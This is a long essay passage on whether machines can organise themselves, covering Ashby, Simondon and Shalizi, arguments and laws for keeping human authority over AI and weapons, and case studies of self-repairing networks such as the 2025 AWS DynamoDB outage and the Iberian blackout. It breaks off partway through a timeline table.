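Machines may need an outside organiser for some deeper reason that a forecast can't reveal, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby seems to supply one. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) recounts that Ashby introduced the term "self-organizing" in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. By 1962 he was arguing that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own organisation.

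The argument depends on definitions. For Ashby a machine is "a set of states closed under a mapping", in the words of the *Machine* entry in the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics. That is, for every state the machine can be in, a rule gives the next state, which is also one of the machine's states. If *s* is the present state and *f* the rule, the next state is *f*(*s*). The machine's organisation is the rule *f*, so a machine that organised itself would have to change *f*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, summarises why Ashby thought this impossible. In symbols, the steps are these:

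1. Suppose the rule depends on the machine's own state, so that in state *s* it follows a rule *f*ₛ. The next state is then *f*ₛ(*s*). But we can write this as a single rule *g*, where *g*(*s*) = *f*ₛ(*s*), and *g* never changes.
2. Suppose instead that the rule depends on an input *x* from outside, so that the next state is *f*(*s*, *x*). A change in *x* does change how the machine gets from one state to the next, but the machine didn't make that change by itself.
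3. Suppose we count the source of *x* as part of the machine. The larger machine has states (*s*, *x*) and, once again, one fixed rule.

In a toy example of this, a room warms by one degree each minute the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off. In the crossed version, somebody has connected the thermostat's wires the wrong way round.

| Wiring | Below 20 degrees | At 20 degrees or above |
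| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | On: one degree warmer | Off: one degree cooler |
| Crossed | Off: one degree cooler | On: one degree warmer |

If the room starts at 20 degrees, the crossed heater comes on and the room keeps getting hotter. A second device can correct this by swapping the wires whenever the temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25. After six minutes the room reaches 26, the device swaps the wires, and the heater goes off. Six minutes later the room is back at 20, and from then on the temperature alternates between 19 and 20.

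Without the second device, the heater could follow a rule that depends on the temperature, behaving as if its wires were crossed from 15 to 25 degrees and as if they were correctly connected outside that range. The room would again warm to 26, but it would then alternate between 25 and 26 forever. The heater would not have reorganised itself, because it would have followed the same rule all along. The second device succeeds where this rule fails because the wires stay swapped after the temperature comes back into range. If we count the heater and the device as one machine, the position of the wires is part of its state, and the machine's rule never changes.

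Ashby's argument requires something outside the heater, but that can be a second machine. *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes him as writing that a machine can appear to organise itself only by "being coupled to another machine". Ashby limited the argument to changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He had no objection to calling machines self-organising if their separate parts simply join up, which he considered "perfectly straightforward". An organiser both connects machines and rearranges them, and Ashby's argument applies only to the rearranging.

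Ashby's own model of the second device, a machine called the homeostat, was cruder than the one in the example. Jeffrey Goldstein describes it in an introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). The homeostat has a few essential variables that must stay within limits. If one goes outside them, a higher level of the machine resets the connections in the lower level at random. If the new connections happen to work, the homeostat survives.

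This counts against Simondon's claim that organising takes anticipation, because the homeostat's upper level anticipates nothing. But chance works only for small systems. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 settings, which a machine could try in about 17 minutes at one per second. Fifty switches have about a million billion settings, which would take some 36 million years at the same speed. Organising larger systems therefore takes a better method than chance, such as the learning that Wiener described. To that extent, Simondon was right that organising takes some foresight.

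Ashby also attacked the common saying that a machine can't select. He argued that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection", in a passage reproduced on the Principia Cybernetica Web. The correctly wired heater selects in this sense when it leaves every other temperature and ends up at 19 or 20 degrees. Shalizi points out that Ashby overstated the case, since some chaotic systems never settle down. A bigger limitation is that the crossed heater also selects, and it selects a room that is far too hot or far too cold. Selecting a *good* state requires a standard, here the range from 15 to 25 degrees, and Ashby's argument doesn't settle who should set it.

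### Who organises the organiser?

The second device's organisation may also need to change. If the owner starts keeping wine in the room, the range from 15 to 25 will be wrong, and on Ashby's argument the device can't change from a bad rule to a good one without help. A third device could reset the range according to what is in the room, but then something may have to reset the third device. This chain doesn't necessarily have to end with a person.

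Ashby gives no support for ending the regress with a person. According to Goldstein, Ashby meant the argument to cover living organisms as well as machines. If a technician's brain has states and a rule that leads from one to the next, the technician can't change that rule unaided either, and in practice technicians change their methods because of training, a colleague's remark or a flood. Wiener called the brain a self-organising system, one that can modify itself into a new machine, but in this looser sense a program that learns to play checkers also organises itself. To end the regress with a person, one would have to show that Ashby's argument applies to machines but not to people.

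The chain can also form a loop, in which two controllers watch each other and each restores the other's settings when they go wrong. Each controller then has an outside organiser that is a machine. The pair as a whole still follows one fixed rule, and a fault that hits both at once may defeat it. But two human technicians can also be disabled by a shared cause, such as food poisoning from the same meal.

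Most real chains are short because at some level nothing needs to change while the system is in use. If the room stays an ordinary living room for 20 years, the heater needs a second device but not a third. Wiener thought that looking for the best policy at every level at once was futile, for machines as well as for people. A fixed rule is also less restrictive than it sounds. The checkers program revised its weights by a fixed procedure, yet it came to play in ways that its author had not foreseen. Whether a particular set of machines needs a person therefore depends on how many levels of reorganisation its circumstances require and whether machines can handle all of them, so the question can't be settled by logic.

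### What people mean by self-organising

Shalizi doubts that most people who talk about self-organisation mean it in Ashby's strict sense, in which a system changes the rule that takes it from one state to the next. In *Self-Organization* (1997), Shalizi defines something as self-organising if, left to itself, it tends to become more organised. Flocks of birds and the nests of social insects are examples.

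Shalizi also proposes measuring the organisation of a process by the amount of information needed to predict what it will do. The process organises itself if that amount grows while the inputs from outside are constant or purely random. Other researchers use nearly the opposite test. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes a view in which a self-organising system loses information and so becomes more predictable. The heater with its second device passes this test but fails Shalizi's. To predict it at the start, you need to know the temperature and the position of the wires, but once it has settled you only need to know whether the room is at 19 or 20.

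Shalizi seems right about ordinary usage. Ashby's conclusion follows from his definitions, but it holds for every system that has states and a fixed rule, so it can't separate machines that need an organiser from those that don't. With Shalizi's definition, one could at least investigate that difference. But, as Shalizi acknowledges, the definition doesn't tell us how to distinguish a thing that organised itself from one that its surroundings organised. An embryo develops in a womb, and a child may learn with or without a teacher. The same difficulty arises with a team of AI agents that divide up their work sensibly, since they learned from text in which people describe how to divide up work.

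"Self-organization" also has a meaning that excludes machines. Keller (2009) recounts in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms* that, from the late 1960s, researchers in the physical sciences used the term for order that arises spontaneously. This grouped living things with thunderstorms and separated both from machines, which depend on an outside designer. But a machine that had a designer may still run without an organiser, as a clock does after its maker dies.

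Some philosophers of biology give Simondon better support. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) object that Ashby describes fixed parts that change their states, whereas a living cell keeps making and replacing its parts. In the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's models of metabolism, functions operate on other functions, so the line between a rule and the states it governs disappears. Bich and Arnellos argue that this kind of self-production can occur only where the parts transform one another as molecules do. If so, living things differ from the machines we have, and Ashby's first step describes them poorly. That would give Simondon a principled reason to say that the interpreter among the machines is *living*. It still wouldn't show that organising machines takes a living thing, because producing oneself and coordinating others are different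 abilities. The warehouse's fleet software directs all the forklifts even though it can't repair the computer it runs on, and a bacterium can't direct forklifts even though it renews its own parts.

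## The case that people must keep authority, and the laws built on it

Someone could accept that machines will soon organise other machines and still hold that people must stay in charge of them. On this view, people should set a system's aims, be able to stop it and answer for what it does, however well it runs without them. The fleet software may route forklifts better than any foreman, but the company still decides how much risk to its packers is acceptable and goes to court if a forklift breaks somebody's leg.

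People who argue that humans must keep authority often do so without mentioning what machines can do. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology the two sides use (ICRC, 2026). A more accurate weapon would not help meet that demand. Because engineering results can't support such a position or easily refute it, it needs a moral argument.

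One reason for people to keep authority is that a machine may pursue the wrong aim, as Wiener's bottle factory did, and somebody should be able to stop it. This reason weakens as evidence grows that a machine has good aims and pursues them reliably. But many people also think that some decisions belong to people, even if a machine would make them better. Voters may choose a worse government than a panel of experts would, but few of us think this entitles the panel to take over. A general who orders an unlawful strike can resign, pay compensation or go to prison, and it's hard to see what any of these would mean for a targeting program. This second reason would weaken only if the moral status of machines changed, and not just their skill.

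### A promise from OpenAI

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next.

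The proposal rests mainly on caution, since its limits change once the safeguards are good enough. The remark about never building superintelligence goes further because it puts control ahead of any benefits superintelligence might bring. It is still only a statement of intent by a company competing to build more capable systems.

OpenAI has also changed its plans for its own research. In October 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki later wrote that by then AI systems might do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". They presented full automation as undesirable for society, but The Decoder leaves open whether the change had social or technical causes. If the engineering was simply slower than planned, the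 change reflects the limits of the machines of 2026 and is little evidence about who ought to be in charge.

"Human control" also leaves open which humans have it. In an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman worried that a few companies or people might control AI, and argued that social choices should steer it. If a superintelligence obeyed three executives, it would be under human control, but society would have no say. Someone who wants people to keep authority for democratic reasons should find that nearly as bad as losing control to the machine.

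### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem of who is responsible for a machine's actions its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This makes responsibility for an ordinary machine fairly easy to assign. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and is to blame if a customer follows the manual and the machine doesn't work as specified. Customers who ignore the manual are responsible for what happens.

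A learning machine acquires some of its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the customer can predict what it will learn, so neither satisfies the condition when the machine does harm. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that they will do some harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

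This goes too far as a claim about the law, which often makes people pay for events they couldn't predict. Many countries hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for what it does, and EU manufacturers must compensate people for harm caused by defective products even if nobody proves negligence. The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software explicitly.

The argument is stronger as a claim about moral blame, because a company can pay compensation without having done wrong. Even so, a company that releases a learning machine knows it can't predict everything the machine will learn. It chose to take that risk, and we can blame it for choosing badly. This reply works well for familiar kinds of harm, such as a forklift hitting someone, but less well when the machine does something no reasonable engineer would have thought to test for. Matthias's gap seems real in those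 cases.

### Tracking and tracing

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. It caught on quickly, partly because nobody had defined it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action in the relevant sense if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

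- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** one can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a forklift in the automated warehouse hits a packer who has crouched behind a pallet to pick up a label. The company wants its forklifts to slow down near people, and this one does slow down for people who are standing. But its vision software was trained on pictures in which nearly everyone was upright, so it classifies a crouching person as a box. The forklift fails the tracking condition because its behaviour varies with posture, which is irrelevant to the company's reason for slowing down. A technician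 in the control room had the forklift on screen and a stop button within reach, but this doesn't affect whether the forklift responds to the right reasons. The technician also had only half a second, which was too little time to press the button.

An engineer at the forklift maker knew about the gap in the pictures but regarded safety on the site as the customer's business. The site manager accepted responsibility for safety, but nobody had told the manager about crouching people. The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the problem and accept responsibility, so the system fails it too.

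The maker could retrain the software on crouching people. The site manager could then attend the tests, learn what the cameras still miss and approve the forklifts for that warehouse based on the results. The forklifts might then run all night with nobody watching and still be under meaningful human control. A technician who approved every manoeuvre without knowing about the blind spot would be a human in the loop but would add very little control. The most useful result of the account is that it separates having authority over a machine from being near it.

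The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The company also wants its pallets out by morning, and a forklift that closely tracked the company's actual priorities could be dangerous to work beside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restrict tracking to relevant moral reasons. This excludes the worst cases, but someone must still decide which reasons are relevant. Tracking also comes in degrees, so a regulator needs to know how much is enough.

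Tracing narrows Matthias's responsibility gap but does not fully close it. The site manager knowingly takes responsibility for the risk that remains after the tests. If the forklifts keep learning, the manager's knowledge of them will go out of date, and the approval will become less justified each month unless somebody repeats the tests.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of what it calls high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. A shop's refund software is probably in neither group.

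The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For Annex I systems the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that the dates were moved because technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

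Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, leave them to the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

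The article then lists five things the system must enable its human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Software that ranks job applicants illustrates them.

| The overseer must be able to | In the case of the hiring software |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the developers tested it mainly on graduates' CVs, and notices when it stops shortlisting anyone over 50 |
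| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong | The recruiter knows that seeing a name at the top of a list makes it tempting to find reasons for putting it there |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview somebody from the bottom of the list |
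| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | The recruiter can suspend the screening without losing any applications |

Most of these tasks belong to a supervisor, but interpreting the output is an interpreter's job, and the power to override it is a small share of authority. None of them requires a person to organise the machines. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. A high-risk system can act by itself if somebody can watch it, understand it and stop it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

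The article goes further for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list, by requiring humans in the loop. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology.

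The word "enable" means that a provider must make oversight possible, but need not guarantee that the overseer will be good at it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. The Act thus has individuals do the supervising and makes organisations responsible for whether those individuals can do it properly. This division is sensible, but its value depends on whether trained people notice a system's mistakes, and experiments on human supervisors provide mixed evidence that they do.

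### Decisions that software takes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited automated decisions since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as medical records.

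The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance they endorsed in 2018, which requires the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally made the final decision.

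In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The United Kingdom had already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. British organisations can now leave most significant decisions to software without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Restrictions like the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a clerk who only clicks "confirm" doesn't count as meaningful involvement in Britain either.

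The change may be small for a loan applicant, because a lender in the EU can often rely on the contract exception and must then offer much the same safeguards. It matters more where an organisation has neither a contract nor consent to rely on. British law now provides for human review mainly after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. That favours people who understand that software turned them down and have time to complain. But a reviewer who sees only contested cases can spend longer on each, and may do more good than one who has to approve every decision.

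### Human judgment and weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. People often cite the directive as requiring a human in the loop before a weapon fires, but it has no such rule. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and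 bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

A drone might circle over a stretch of coast for two hours, looking for enemy radar. With a human in the loop, it sends a picture of any radar it finds and waits for approval, so it doesn't attack if the enemy jams the radio link. Under the American standard, the commander's judgment before the launch may be enough, provided it rested on good information about what was in the area, and the drone can then attack with the link jammed. If a fishing boat with a similar radar arrives after an hour, the commander's judgment is out of date and there may be no way to revise it. The word "appropriate" allows the standard to vary with the weapon and the situation, which armed forces reasonably want, but it also makes it difficult to show that anyone has broken the rule.

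Since 2024 a group of government experts has been working on similar wording as it drafts possible elements of an agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the group, reported in March 2026 that some states want new rules to bridge accountability gaps. According to ThePrint, they are concerned that the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. This is Matthias's problem in a military setting. The draft offered a partial answer by stating that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed that statement in *Box V* (2026). But declaring that people remain responsible doesn't ensure that anyone knows enough about a weapon to be justly blamed for what it does.

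The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its working description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. According to an automatic transcript of another United Nations session, the chair explained that it also matters who picks the targets. Officers who identify a particular enemy formation have chosen the group of targets themselves. If they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon chooses which ones to attack, the weapon falls within the description.

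Delegates also argued over how to describe the human role. An earlier draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which later became "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that neither "control" nor "judgment" should require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. None of the drafters intended the phrase to require a human in the loop for every shot, but Turkey's statement shows how much less human involvement it could allow.

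On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the convention gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, sought a binding protocol, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support one or are open to negotiating it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of these three could block a treaty.

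Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International was harsher, describing it in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) as "pushing the can down the road for two more years." Drafting a text is more than the parties had managed before, but they still disagree about what human control requires, and the states most likely to field these weapons have the least reason to settle the question quickly.

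### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that rules which keep a person near an automated system can end up protecting the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes people who take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the machine, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

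One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The indicator light on the control panel depended on the signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's position, so the operators believed it was shut and made the situation worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. They had acted on what a panel designed by other people showed them, though it was easy to call the accident operator error.

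The case of Elaine Herzberg is less clear-cut. An Uber test car hit and killed her in 2018 as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had neglected the job by looking at a phone, but the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

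Elish's objection that somebody is blamed unjustly fits with Matthias's claim that nobody is justly to blame. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, people look for someone to take it, and the nearest operator is an easy choice.

A defender of human authority can accept Elish's criticism of giving people responsibility without control, and reply that the remedy is to match the two. The tracing condition does this in theory, because under it an accident can't be traced to a technician who was never told what the machine couldn't detect. Article 26 attempts it in law by requiring the deployer to give overseers real authority and support. This is a good reply to the claim that people shouldn't have authority at all, but it is less reassuring about what happens after an accident, when the company has lawyers and the technician's name is in the log. The safeguard works only if courts and investigators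 are willing to look beyond the technician to the people higher up, as the accident investigators did in Tempe but the prosecutors did not.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms to help make decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and still others require that human input be meaningful.

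Green found that these policies depend on abilities that the evidence suggests people mostly lack. Officials are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often fail to improve its results. Green therefore concluded that a policy of human oversight lets a government adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that a person will catch its mistakes. This makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so nobody has to ask whether the government should use it.

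*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Article 14 relies on a safeguard without evidence that it works. This is a reasonable criticism of the duty to remain aware of automation bias, since knowing about a bias is a weak protection against it. It is less fair to the Act as a whole, because Article 14 intends human oversight particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements.

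Green's remedy also keeps people in authority. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. Green objects to relying on a supervisor who can't do the job, and wants people to exercise more authority earlier. Defenders of individual review can accept most of this and still want a person to hear appeals from people the algorithm has treated wrongly, because even an algorithm that deserved approval will make some mistakes.

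Australia's Robodebt scheme supports both sides. Before 2015, government staff checked suspected overpayments of welfare benefits by hand, sometimes by getting pay records from employers. From 2015 the government increasingly left the work to software, which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when they had rightly claimed benefits. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people. A clerk with time to look at the payslips could have cancelled the student's debt. But only ministers and senior officials could have stopped the averaging, and a Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal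 advice against it before the scheme began.

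## Whether automated networks run and repair themselves

Simondon's claim about the organiser can be tested against evidence from engineering, unlike the moral case for human authority. Some of the best evidence comes from networks much older than AI agents.

### Machines that reroute and restart

A router is a computer that passes data on towards its destination. Suppose a company has routers in Leeds, Sheffield, Birmingham and London. Its engineers have given each cable a number, and the routers use the path with the lowest total. The path from Leeds to London totals 4 through Sheffield and 5 through Birmingham, so data from Leeds goes through Sheffield. Then a digger cuts the cable between Sheffield and London.

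Many organisations run their internal routers on a set of rules called OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), under which neighbouring routers send each other a short message every few seconds. When the messages stop, the routers at the two ends of the cable send out a notice that the link is down, and the other routers pass it on until all of them have it. Each router then recalculates its shortest paths from the same map of the network. The Leeds router switches to Birmingham, and the Sheffield router starts sending its London traffic back through Leeds. This usually takes less than a minute and needs no central program or engineer to direct it, although someone will eventually have to mend the cable.

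Networks that belong to different organisations connect through the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach and through which other networks, and withdraws the announcement if the route fails. Routers choose among these routes using rules that people wrote, often for commercial reasons. They handle broken cables much better than false announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing its own route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, routers around the world accepted it, and much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours, until engineers at other companies corrected the routes.

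Data centres use cluster managers, programs that spread other programs over many computers. The best known is Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014. An engineer specifies, for example, that five copies of a shop's website should be running, and the cluster manager keeps checking how many are. If a computer running two of them loses power, the cluster manager starts two more on other computers. If a bug makes the website crash, the cluster manager keeps restarting it, but this doesn't fix the bug, so the crashes continue until a programmer does.

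Driverless metros do the same kind of coordination with passengers on board. Each train sends its position to a trackside computer, which calculates how far the train can safely go, while other programs keep the timetable. The International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in 2018, with just over 1,000 km of track. Riyadh opened another six lines, totalling 176 km, between December 2024 and January 2025. Control-room staff are still on the loop and mostly supervise, though someone may have to walk to a broken-down train and drive it by hand.

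As Simondon could reply, people wrote the rules for all these systems, much as a person tunes his oscillators. But when a cable breaks, the routers find a new path, and that is an organiser's job. He can then defend only the weaker meaning of "permanent", that people can leave for a while but never for good, and breakdowns are the best test of that claim.

### What autonomic computing left to people

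In October 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. Two of its researchers described a remedy in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), in which administrators would supply high-level objectives and the systems would configure, tune, repair and protect themselves. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought.

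In this design, every component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out. The components find one another through directories and negotiate over services. A component that gets poor service may look for another supplier without diagnosing what went wrong.

Kephart and Chess illustrate self-repair with a hypothetical accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic program uses log files and the dependencies between modules to trace the problem to one of the three. It then sends a report to a software developer, so even in this vision of the future, a person fixes the faulty module. Elsewhere in the article, the system first looks for a known software patch and alerts a programmer only if there is none.

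Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control in stages. Programs would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later take the lower-level decisions. People would still set the goals. Kephart and Chess warned that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human errors but "greatly magnify the consequences" of any error in specifying a goal. They also thought it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a real one, so some faults will first appear in use.

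### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, found such a fault on the night of 19 October 2025. The fault was in the automation that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program that needs DynamoDB looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine to contact. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change constantly as machines fail or AWS adds new ones.

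AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that keep the records current. A Planner monitors the machines and regularly produces a new plan for sharing traffic among them. Enactors put the plans into effect. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations, so that the failure of one can't stop the updates. An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. The failure in northern Virginia went like this:

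1. One Enactor met unusual delays while applying its plan. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
2. A faster Enactor applied one of the newer plans and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had passed its check, but the result was long out of date.
4. The faster Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

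At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs in the region could no longer make new connections to DynamoDB. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had taken temporary measures, which also repaired some internal tools they needed to finish the work. They restored the DNS records at 2:25.

Restoring the database then caused another failure. AWS rents out virtual computers, and the program that manages the physical servers behind them has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. Many leases had lapsed while DynamoDB was unreachable. The program now tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several fixes, and at 4:14 they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, which cleared the queues.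 All the leases were restored by 5:28.

Later that morning, health checks began failing on healthy machines whose network settings hadn't fully arrived. Automatic safeguards then took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched that automation off at 9:36 a.m. and back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it started, though operators were still restoring some database clusters early the next morning.

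Most of the damage came from programs working as intended. The clean-up deleted an old plan, and the health checks removed machines that failed a test. AWS ran three Enactors to make the service more resilient, but this race couldn't have happened with only one. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and promised to fix the fault and add protections before re-enabling them.

### The Iberian blackout

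Excessive voltage caused the grids of Spain and Portugal to collapse at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many generators absorb some, as do shunt reactors, large coils that Spanish operators connected by hand when the voltage was high.

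The following times come mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Balkan Green Energy News gives the time restoration began.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 p.m. | Power flows oscillate twice; operators in Spain and France damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
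| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
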